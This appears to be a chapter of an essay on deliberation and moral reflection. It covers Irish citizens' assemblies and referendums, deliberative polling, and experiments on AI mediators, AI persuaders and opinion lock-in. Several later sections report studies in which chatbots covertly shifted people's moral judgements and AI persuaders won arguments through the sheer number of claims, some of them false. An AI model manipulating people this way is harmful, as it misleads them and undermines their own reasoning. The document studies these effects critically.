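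A parliamentary committee then took evidence for three months. *Committee recommends repealing the Eighth* (2017) reports that it voted 14–6 for repeal, and 12–5 with four abstentions for legal abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Against the assembly's advice, the committee recommended deleting the article without replacing it, according to the Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017). The text the government put to voters was closer to the assembly's version, since it replaced the article with a sentence allowing the Oireachtas to regulate abortion by law.

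On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted Yes on a turnout of 64% (official result, as printed in Ipsos MRBI, 2018). The assembly's 64% came from a vote on a different question, abortion without restriction, although Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match striking. On whether to keep the article, 87% of members wanted a change, some of them perhaps only a small one, compared with 66% of voters. On abortion without restriction, the assembly's 64% compares with 52% in RTÉ's exit poll who favoured abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Members were more in favour of change than the public on both questions.

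### The decades before the weekends

Laffoy counted 80 hours of active participation per member, not including reading at home. Over five months, the roughly 90 members put in some 7,200 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. But the whole process took 22 months from Laffoy's appointment to the referendum, and abortion services under the new law began in January 2019.

The argument had been going on for much longer, with nearly 35 years between the two referendums. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a risk of suicide could justify an abortion, and voters refused that year and again in 2002 to remove this ground. In 1992 they also approved rights to travel abroad for an abortion and to receive information about it. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in a Galway hospital, where staff had refused her request for a termination during a miscarriage. The next year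 the Oireachtas passed a law setting out when doctors could act to save a woman's life.

Much of what the 25 experts told the assembly came from those years. An assembly in 1983 could have heard the same ethical arguments, but nobody could have told it how courts and hospitals would apply the amendment. In this respect, the assembly still needed the decades of experience that the experts summarised over five weekends.

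The assembly also changed few votes directly. In RTÉ's exit poll, 75% of voters said they had always known how they would vote, 8% said they decided after Halappanavar's death, 12% during the referendum campaign and 1% after the assembly. People are often wrong about when they made up their minds, and many would like to think they never wavered, but even with a large error, the assembly's share would be small. O'Malley, a political scientist, complains that the attention given to the assembly ignores years of work by pro-choice activists, and says opinion had not changed in the years before the vote.

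Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, in *When mini publics and maxi publics coincide*, found that most members favoured more liberal abortion laws from the outset, though a fair number were undecided, and that the group became more liberal as it went on. So the assembly may have mattered mainly to politicians. Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) says that some commentators in 2017 thought the assembly's recommendations were out of step with the public, and that polls seemed to support that view. Without the assembly, a cautious government might have offered voters something narrower or waited longer.

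Whether all this took too long depends on what one thinks of abortion. In 2016, 3,265 women who had abortions in England and Wales gave Irish addresses. In 2019, the first year of the new law, doctors in Ireland carried out 6,666 terminations. Someone who is pro-choice will count the journeys and the women refused treatment as harm caused by delay, while someone who is pro-life will think that the amendment was saving lives and that the harm began when it was repealed. In the model of expected loss, h is positive for one and negative for the other, so they could agree about everything else in the model and still disagree about how long to wait.

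The new text made the law easier to change. Before 2018, allowing abortion on wider grounds required a referendum. The Oireachtas can now loosen or tighten the law by an ordinary vote. But a later vote cannot undo a termination, or a pregnancy that a woman had to continue against her will.

### Two proposals that voters rejected

The assembly on gender equality had a much wider subject. It met in person for one full weekend in February 2020, stopped because of the pandemic, and held seven online meetings between October 2020 and April 2021. Members reduced more than 500 possible recommendations to 45, on matters from childcare to domestic violence (Citizens' Assembly, 2023).

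Three of the 45 recommendations concerned the constitution, and voters later decided on proposals arising from two of them. One was to protect family life outside marriage as well as within it. The other was to replace a 1937 clause under which the State should try to ensure that mothers need not take paid work "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The members wanted the new clause to oblige the State to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. They discussed these clauses at only two meetings, a year apart.

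| | Abortion | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly members voting for change | 87% (April 2017) | 98.9% (April 2021) | 94.4% (April 2021) |
| Parliamentary committee reported | December 2017 | December 2022 | December 2022 |
| Referendum | May 2018 | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Voters in favour | 66.4% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
| Turnout | 64% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports the 2024 results. The care proposal's defeat was the largest in Irish referendum history, according to VOA, although most parties supported both proposals and polls had predicted they would pass.

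This process took almost three years from the assembly's vote to the referendum, compared with 13 months for abortion. But members had spent far less time on the subject, and the public had argued about it much less.

### Why the public did not follow

Some people blame the government for changing the wording. *Unfinished Democracy* (2022), an Oireachtas committee report, included draft text to carry out the assembly's recommendations. In the version on care that Glennon quotes, the State "shall" take reasonable measures to support care inside and outside the family. The government's version said only that the State would "strive" to support care, and covered only care within families. Glennon thinks the government seems to have wanted to avoid an obligation enforceable in court. A carer who agreed with everything the assembly had said could therefore reasonably have voted No.

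The weaker wording explains only part of the defeat. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), from Ireland's electoral commission, is based on interviews with 3,557 people leaving polling stations. Among those who voted No on care, 25% cited a lack of clarity or information, 16% saw no need for change, and 12% disliked vague or confusing wording. Only 8% mentioned a reduced responsibility for the State. The family proposal was much closer to the assembly's recommendation, and it still lost by more than two to one.

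A weakness of the survey is that No voters seem to have avoided the interviewers. Only 57% of those interviewed said they had voted No on the family proposal, compared with 67.7% at the polls. Those who refused to talk may have had different reasons for their vote.

The campaign was also rushed. The Irish Times (2024) pointed out that officials had worked on the wording in private for months and left the public little time to consider it. CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage* says that the government published the wording in December 2023, about three months before the vote, and gave itself only six weeks to explain the proposals and persuade people. But voters in 2018 had the final text for only about eleven weeks, so a short last stage does not by itself make a referendum fail. Most people already knew what they thought about abortion by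 2018, but few can have had a settled opinion in 2024 about what a "durable relationship" was.

The government's family proposal would have protected families based on marriage or on "other durable relationships". Glennon notes that the government never worked out what this would mean in law, or what extra support carers would get. In 2018, by contrast, it had told voters what law it would introduce if they voted Yes. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values* (2024) adds that the constitution had plainly blocked abortion and same-sex marriage, while the 2024 proposals were more abstract statements. If the government could already help carers and unmarried families by ordinary law, voters had less reason to risk an amendment they didn't understand.

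The assembly had left these details open on purpose. Its chair, Catherine Day, writes that some members were uncomfortable debating constitutional wording, and that after much discussion they agreed it wasn't their job to draft legislation. This was sensible for people working online in their spare time, but it meant nobody tested the most contested phrase on them. The government could have brought the members back for a day to look at its final text, and they might have asked the questions voters asked three months later.

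An assembly's vote is evidence of what similar people would think after the same briefings and discussions, which voters at large don't get. In the 2024 survey, only about half of respondents knew there had been an assembly on gender equality. People who know about an assembly can treat its verdict as a recommendation from citizens like themselves, but they have to trust it, because they haven't heard what its members heard.

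Some evidence still suggests that assemblies help voters. Suiter and Reidy (2020), in *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates*, found that Irish voters' choices matched their core values more closely in referendums that followed a deliberative stage. But the referendums also differed in subject, which may explain part of the result, because it is easier to know how one's values apply to abortion or marriage than to a technical amendment. The study also predates the 2024 votes.

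### How much a weekend changes opinions

An Irish assembly has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell what effect the discussion had. Deliberative polling, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, makes this easier. Researchers survey a random sample and give its members balanced briefing materials. The members then discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question competing experts, after which researchers survey them again in confidence. The groups do not have to reach agreement.

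In September 2019, for an event called America in One Room, Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. A separate sample of more than 800 people answered the same questions without attending.

Some of the changes were large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from about 60% to 20%. Supporters of the two parties moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided them, and became less hostile towards each other. The comparison group showed no similar changes.

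Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and reported the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). Those who had attended still differed from the comparison group in how they meant to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. So the weekend had some effect that lasted a year, far longer than the three months for which Broockman and Kalla tracked the effects of their doorstep conversations. But people can stay more engaged without keeping every opinion they formed that weekend.

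The experiment is good evidence that people change their minds when they have time and information, but weaker evidence that they change them for the better. Moving towards the other party is an improvement only if the truth lies between the two. In 1800, an opponent of slavery who moved towards the slave owners' position would have moved away from the truth. The briefing materials also matter a great deal, because if the experts of the day share a mistake, as many did about eugenics, a balanced summary of their views will pass it on.

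### When discussion makes people more extreme

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a different kind of discussion in Colorado, with 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They checked that the participants had the politics expected of their city and put them in ten groups of about six, each from a single city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on an answer.

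The participants also recorded their opinions in private before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened.

This is group polarisation, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already leaned. One explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for their own side. Another is that they don't want to look less committed than the rest. The private answers make it unlikely that people were only trying to impress their neighbours.

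Defenders of deliberative polling reply that their method avoids this by mixing people with different views and giving each group a moderator and balanced materials. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, comparing opinions before and after discussion for 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They found no routine or strong polarisation, and if anything a faint movement towards the middle. Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado experiment in several ways, so we can't tell whether the mixing, the moderators or the lack of pressure to agree explains the different result.

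The Irish assemblies fall somewhere between the two. Members came from all over the country, had facilitators and voted in secret. But the members of the abortion assembly leaned towards liberalisation at the start and moved further that way, as group polarisation predicts. The same shift would also be expected if the evidence favoured liberalisation, so we can't tell from its direction which happened.

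The gender equality assembly is more worrying. Its small groups had to agree on a few priorities at the end of most meetings, as the groups in Colorado did. Day writes that in the optional evening sessions members mostly asked for more ambition, earlier dates and stronger wording. By the final vote on family life, almost nobody was left to argue the case that two-thirds of voters would later find persuasive. A critic could call that polarisation, though a defender could say that the members had learned how badly off many carers were and the voters hadn't.

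Facilitators can help prevent a few people from dominating the discussion. In October and November 2020, about 30% of the members who answered surveys thought this was happening. After the organisers gave the facilitators new guidance, the figure dropped to 16% in December and stayed below that afterwards. No more than about 6% at any meeting said that a facilitator had pushed his or her own ideas. A moderator, human or AI, can share out speaking time and read out an argument that nobody in the room has made. But people who believe the argument will usually defend it better, and they will notice when a reply misses the point.

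## Experiments on AI as mediator, persuader and source of opinions

Researchers have recently tested whether AI can do some of a facilitator's work, and whether it can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. Others have studied what happens to opinions when people learn from AI models that have learned from people. Most of the experiments last minutes or hours, so we can learn much more from them about how fast opinions change than about whether the new opinions are better.

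### How the Habermas Machine writes a group's opinion

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that researchers at Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

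Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph, usually giving an opinion and a reason. One model reads the paragraphs and drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each statement, based on what that person wrote.

The system turns the predictions into a ranking for each person and counts the rankings as ballots in a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that rankings make it harder to gain influence by exaggerating. If the system added up strengths of feeling instead, a person who claimed to hate a draft could outweigh two who mildly liked it. The counting method also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

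The five people themselves then rank the leading drafts and write private critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and holds another simulated election. Finally, the participants rank the revised statements and choose between the best early statement and the best revised one. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question. The participants never speak to one another, which keeps a confident speaker from dominating but also removes the chance to get to know people on the other side.

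### How much the groups changed

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, each with one member acting as mediator. Mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the system would compare with professional mediators.

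The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so each person who joins the majority adds 40 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

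Reading one another's opinions did not by itself bring group members closer together, so the mediation seems to have mattered. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, who hears everyone privately.

By one measure, the statements represented minority members fairly. Minority members made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements, rising to 36% after the critiques. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

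The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The members considered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, whereas members of Ireland's abortion assembly spent 80 hours on one subject. Most of the time saved came from leaving out the stage in which members learn about the subject from expert evidence and testimony.

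### What later studies have added

The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and handled groups of about five people. Tessler and his colleagues think newer models could let hundreds of people deliberate together. In their 2026 paper, they give the example of American kidney transplants, where patients, doctors and officials took 20 years to agree on a fairer rule for allocating organs. How much time an AI mediator would have saved depends on how much of the 20 years was spent finding a rule everyone could accept.

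Larger groups may be harder to represent fairly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which several models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing the opinions of people who considered themselves in a minority. The Habermas Machine may have avoided this because its simulated election gives each person a vote, which an ordinary summary does not. Nobody has shown that the election still protects minorities with a thousand voters.

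People's attention also limits how much time AI can save. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't reduce the time participants spend reading and writing, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

Experiments with AI agents alone give reasons for caution about that. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), several agents discussed uncontroversial moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. Facts dropped out during the discussions, and the group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of the cases. The agents' consensus also tended to match what the underlying model would have said without discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that agents may appear to reach agreement when their positions never really differed.

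Recent studies of AI-assisted deliberation between people have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three deciding how to divide money between charities were equally satisfied with and without an AI facilitator, and felt about equally well heard. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI helped people examine their own views before they met. The distance between the most extreme opinions in these groups fell by 0.56 during the discussion, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in groups that prepared in other ways. The AI did not change the overall direction in which opinions moved, which is some evidence that it wasn't steering people. But the researchers say that a change of opinion is neither good nor bad in itself.

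### Whether agreement measures quality

The Habermas Machine chooses statements by how much it predicts participants will agree with them, and it cannot check facts. Tessler and his colleagues acknowledge that if participants' opinions are ill-informed, the resulting statement may be too. A balanced briefing can similarly pass on a mistake that all its experts share.

Searching for agreement may also favour vague wording, like "gradually" in the 1792 motion on the slave trade. A system that compares dozens of drafts could find a word like that in seconds. The 2024 experiments are somewhat reassuring, because 155 outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. But none of those statements was going to become law, so the participants had little reason to care about loopholes.

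Some critics think agreement is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply to this kind of worry by saying that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. That answers the objection where the statement is only a summary, but a legislature still has to decide which side's policy to adopt.

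*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging these systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of by user satisfaction. It warns that people often prefer to have their opinions confirmed and avoid conflict. A system that learned from their ratings might therefore leave out the objections they most needed to hear.

### AI against debate champions and professional canvassers

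AI can also argue for one side instead of mediating neutrally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that discussed something non-political. They did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People then rated the proposal again, and the researchers measured persuasion by comparing the ratings of people in the persuasive conversations with those of people in the non-political ones.

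The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some prepared extensively. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

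| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' lead is calculated from their own experiment alone. Calculated the same way, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. Their own performance improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

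In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

These were paid participants talking to strangers by text. A canvasser on a doorstep can build rapport more easily than someone in a chat window, and a friend may be more persuasive than either. The AI also replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54, and nobody could paste in prepared text. Political campaigns can presumably use AI in the same way, so it is fair to include the speed difference when comparing who would win an argument by text.

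### Persuasion by true and false claims

When the researchers made the AI write at the speed and length of a human debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that people responded to the number of claims whether or not they were true.

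People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated just as strongly as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

This directly threatens accelerated reflection, which depends on AI giving people many more arguments in a short time and on people keeping the good ones. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, AI could bring a society to a conclusion in a month without making that conclusion more likely to be right. In the model of expected loss, T would fall while p stayed the same or rose. Wei Dai's worry that AI will become better at persuasion than at philosophy would then apply even to models with no hidden motive, since a model instructed to persuade would produce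 as many claims as it could.

There are reasons to be less pessimistic. People in these conversations heard only one side, and a second AI might have exposed the first one's false claims. Some of the models were also more accurate than the human persuaders, so talking to them might leave voters better informed than ordinary campaigning. Hackenburg and his colleagues also can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, and that argument could be a good one. Still, someone who can't tell which claims are false will struggle to judge a debate between two AIs.

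### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they used the same statistical methods as before.

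That decay is a reason to let some calendar time pass before a decision becomes binding. On these figures, a burst of AI persuasion would have about a seventh as much effect on a vote held many months later as on one held the next day. Waiting would weaken the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones, so it protects people from sudden changes without making their eventual choice more accurate. It would also help less if people kept talking to the AI. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

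Two experiments on moral judgement found effects that lasted for at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient, as the instructions required, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated it as no more convincing than a control chatbot that had not changed their judgements.

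*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) likewise reports that two weeks after talking to a model, people still leaned towards its moral principles. For example, those who had talked to a model that emphasised duties gave duties more weight than they had at the start.

A study of 53 people can easily exaggerate an effect, and two weeks is a short time. But a chatbot that can make people either stricter or more lenient on request is not helping them find out which is right. People in AI-assisted reflection would need to know their adviser's instructions, which these participants could not detect.

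### When people and models learn from each other

AI could narrow a society's opinions even if nobody used it to persuade. Models learn from what people write and from which answers people prefer. People then take opinions from the models, and developers train new models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop may entrench false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. This is close to value lock-in but also covers beliefs about matters of fact.

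They begin with a mathematical model. There are N agents, of which one is an AI and the other N − 1 are people, and everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps collecting independent, noisy evidence about it. The AI learns from everyone's current opinion and gives it a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party's stated confidence completely, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. The population locks in to a false estimate when

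(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

A person's opinion is counted twice when it influences the AI's opinion and then returns in the AI's answer as apparently independent support. Each trip around this loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is more than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early opinions outweigh everything people learn later. If it is 1 or less, the estimates eventually reach the truth. With 100 people, the product is exactly 1 when the trust weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, and slightly more trust in either direction causes lock-in.

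With a million people, weights of just over 0.001 would be enough, but the condition is harder to meet than that suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and may be influenced less by a poll of five million than by a talk with five friends. The theorem also doesn't show how far the final estimate will be from the truth. If many people start with independent evidence and no shared bias, their early average could be quite accurate. The danger is greater if they start with a shared mistake, as many educated people did about eugenics, because the loop leaves later evidence too little weight to correct it.

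The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing members of the public. The agents began with opinions from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another AI that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics the agents ended up close together near one extreme. In one case, opinions that had started in two opposing clusters were almost identical after 200 rounds.

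The same small model simulated both the public and the authority. *The Deliberative Illusion* found that agents often converge on what their underlying model already favours, so some of the convergence here may not come from the loop. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics, whereas people might change their minds after seeing what happened to a country with a shrinking population.

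The researchers analysed 837,989 real conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models trained on newer human data narrow people's thinking, variety should start to fall faster when an updated model arrives. On the researchers' main measure, this happened at all three updates they could examine.

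Other results were less consistent. Over the year, the variety of value-laden ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When the researchers tracked each of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. Variety of subject is also different from variety of opinion. People who learned to use a chatbot for fewer kinds of task would raise fewer subjects without agreeing more about them.

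The hypothesis is plausible, but no one has yet shown that it describes the real world. Qiu and his colleagues suggest that developers could test it by randomly varying what their chatbots show to different users. In accelerated reflection, the loop would most harm the independent checks. If a million people and several AI models agreed on a moral question after years of learning from one another, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it appeared.

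### Building in consensus or building in progress

Qiu had earlier led a different team on *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tried to prevent lock-in by teaching models how values change. The researchers collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time. They then set AI systems three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting how values will change next, and interacting with the simulated people of each century without holding back their progress.

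It is a useful way to study change over centuries without waiting for it. But in the second and third tasks, an AI scores better the closer it brings values to those of later centuries. This assumes that later values are better, the same assumption that makes it hard to judge past moral changes without hindsight. A high-scoring AI would be good at predicting what people will come to believe, including moral fads. The historical models are also modern models further trained on old texts, so the simulated people of the thirteenth century may have some modern ideas.

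Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that if developers build current moral consensus into their systems, people will turn to machines that confirm it when they might otherwise have listened to reformers. People tend to trust systems that give the answers they expect, and the more they rely on a system, the less they question it. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, which still contains rules from the time of masters and servants because later law built on them.

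Building in more progressive values also raises a problem of legitimacy, since a small group of engineers would be choosing the values for everybody else. People may also reject the advice. They often resent those who seem morally superior and distrust outsiders, and a machine that lectures them could seem to be both. Kenward and Sinclair expected machines to be limited to weak methods of persuasion, such as giving sensible reasons.

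Recent experiments cast doubt on that last prediction. AI has persuaded people more effectively than expert humans by giving them many reasons and facts. People in those conversations did not know for certain they were talking to a machine, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If people will accept progressive advice from machines after all, the objection about legitimacy becomes more serious, because the engineers' choice of values would have a real effect.

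Developers could instead build systems that give the best case for several views and let the user decide. This would avoid some of the dilemma, but somebody would still have to choose which views to include. Someone listing the reasonable opinions about the slave trade in 1787 might have left out immediate emancipation.

### Why slow answers seem wiser

People may also judge moral advice by how long it takes. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* summarises twelve experiments, with 6,971 participants, in which people thought better of an AI when it took longer over a moral trade-off than over a non-moral trade-off with the same structure. This held for trolley problems and for dividing scarce resources, and even when the slower decision led to a worse result. The effect disappeared when the choice was not moral or involved no trade-off.

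Yang attributes this mainly to a rule of thumb about people. We expect a good person to find a hard moral choice difficult, and we expect the same of a machine. The effect had little to do with how good participants thought the AI's decision was.

NYU's *Faster Isn't Better* describes research in which people asking ordinary questions rated a chatbot most useful when its answers were delayed by nine seconds. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* suggests that users may take a pause as a sign that the AI is thinking. A developer could therefore make moral advice seem wiser by delaying it.

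This weakens arguments for slow reflection that rest on how responsible it feels. A society might reject a good conclusion because AI helped it get there in a week, or accept a bad one because a commission spent ten years on it. Slowness can still have benefits. The limits on the AI in the persuasion experiment removed its advantage over trained humans, probably because people received fewer claims. But a pause before an equally long message would not reduce the number of claims.

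### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

The longest follow-up in these AI experiments lasted about ten months and concerned opinions on policy. No published experiment seems to have gone back years later to re-examine moral conclusions that people reached with AI's help. None seems to have compared a group that reflected quickly with AI to a group that spent much longer on the same question without it, which would be the most direct test of whether AI can reduce T without increasing p.

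Researchers could easily do one part of this by again surveying the 200 members of the virtual assembly, who gave their opinions in 2023. That would show whether their opinions had lasted, but not whether those opinions were right.

A better experiment would use a moral question that a city could act on and later change its policy about, such as who should get priority for public housing. Some groups of residents might spend a weekend on the question with an AI mediator, while others met monthly for a year without one. Each group would write a rule, and randomly chosen districts would adopt it. Three years later, people who had received homes and people still on the waiting list could judge the results without knowing which kind of group had written their district's rule. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counted as a bad result, and include people who expected to lose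 from the new rules.
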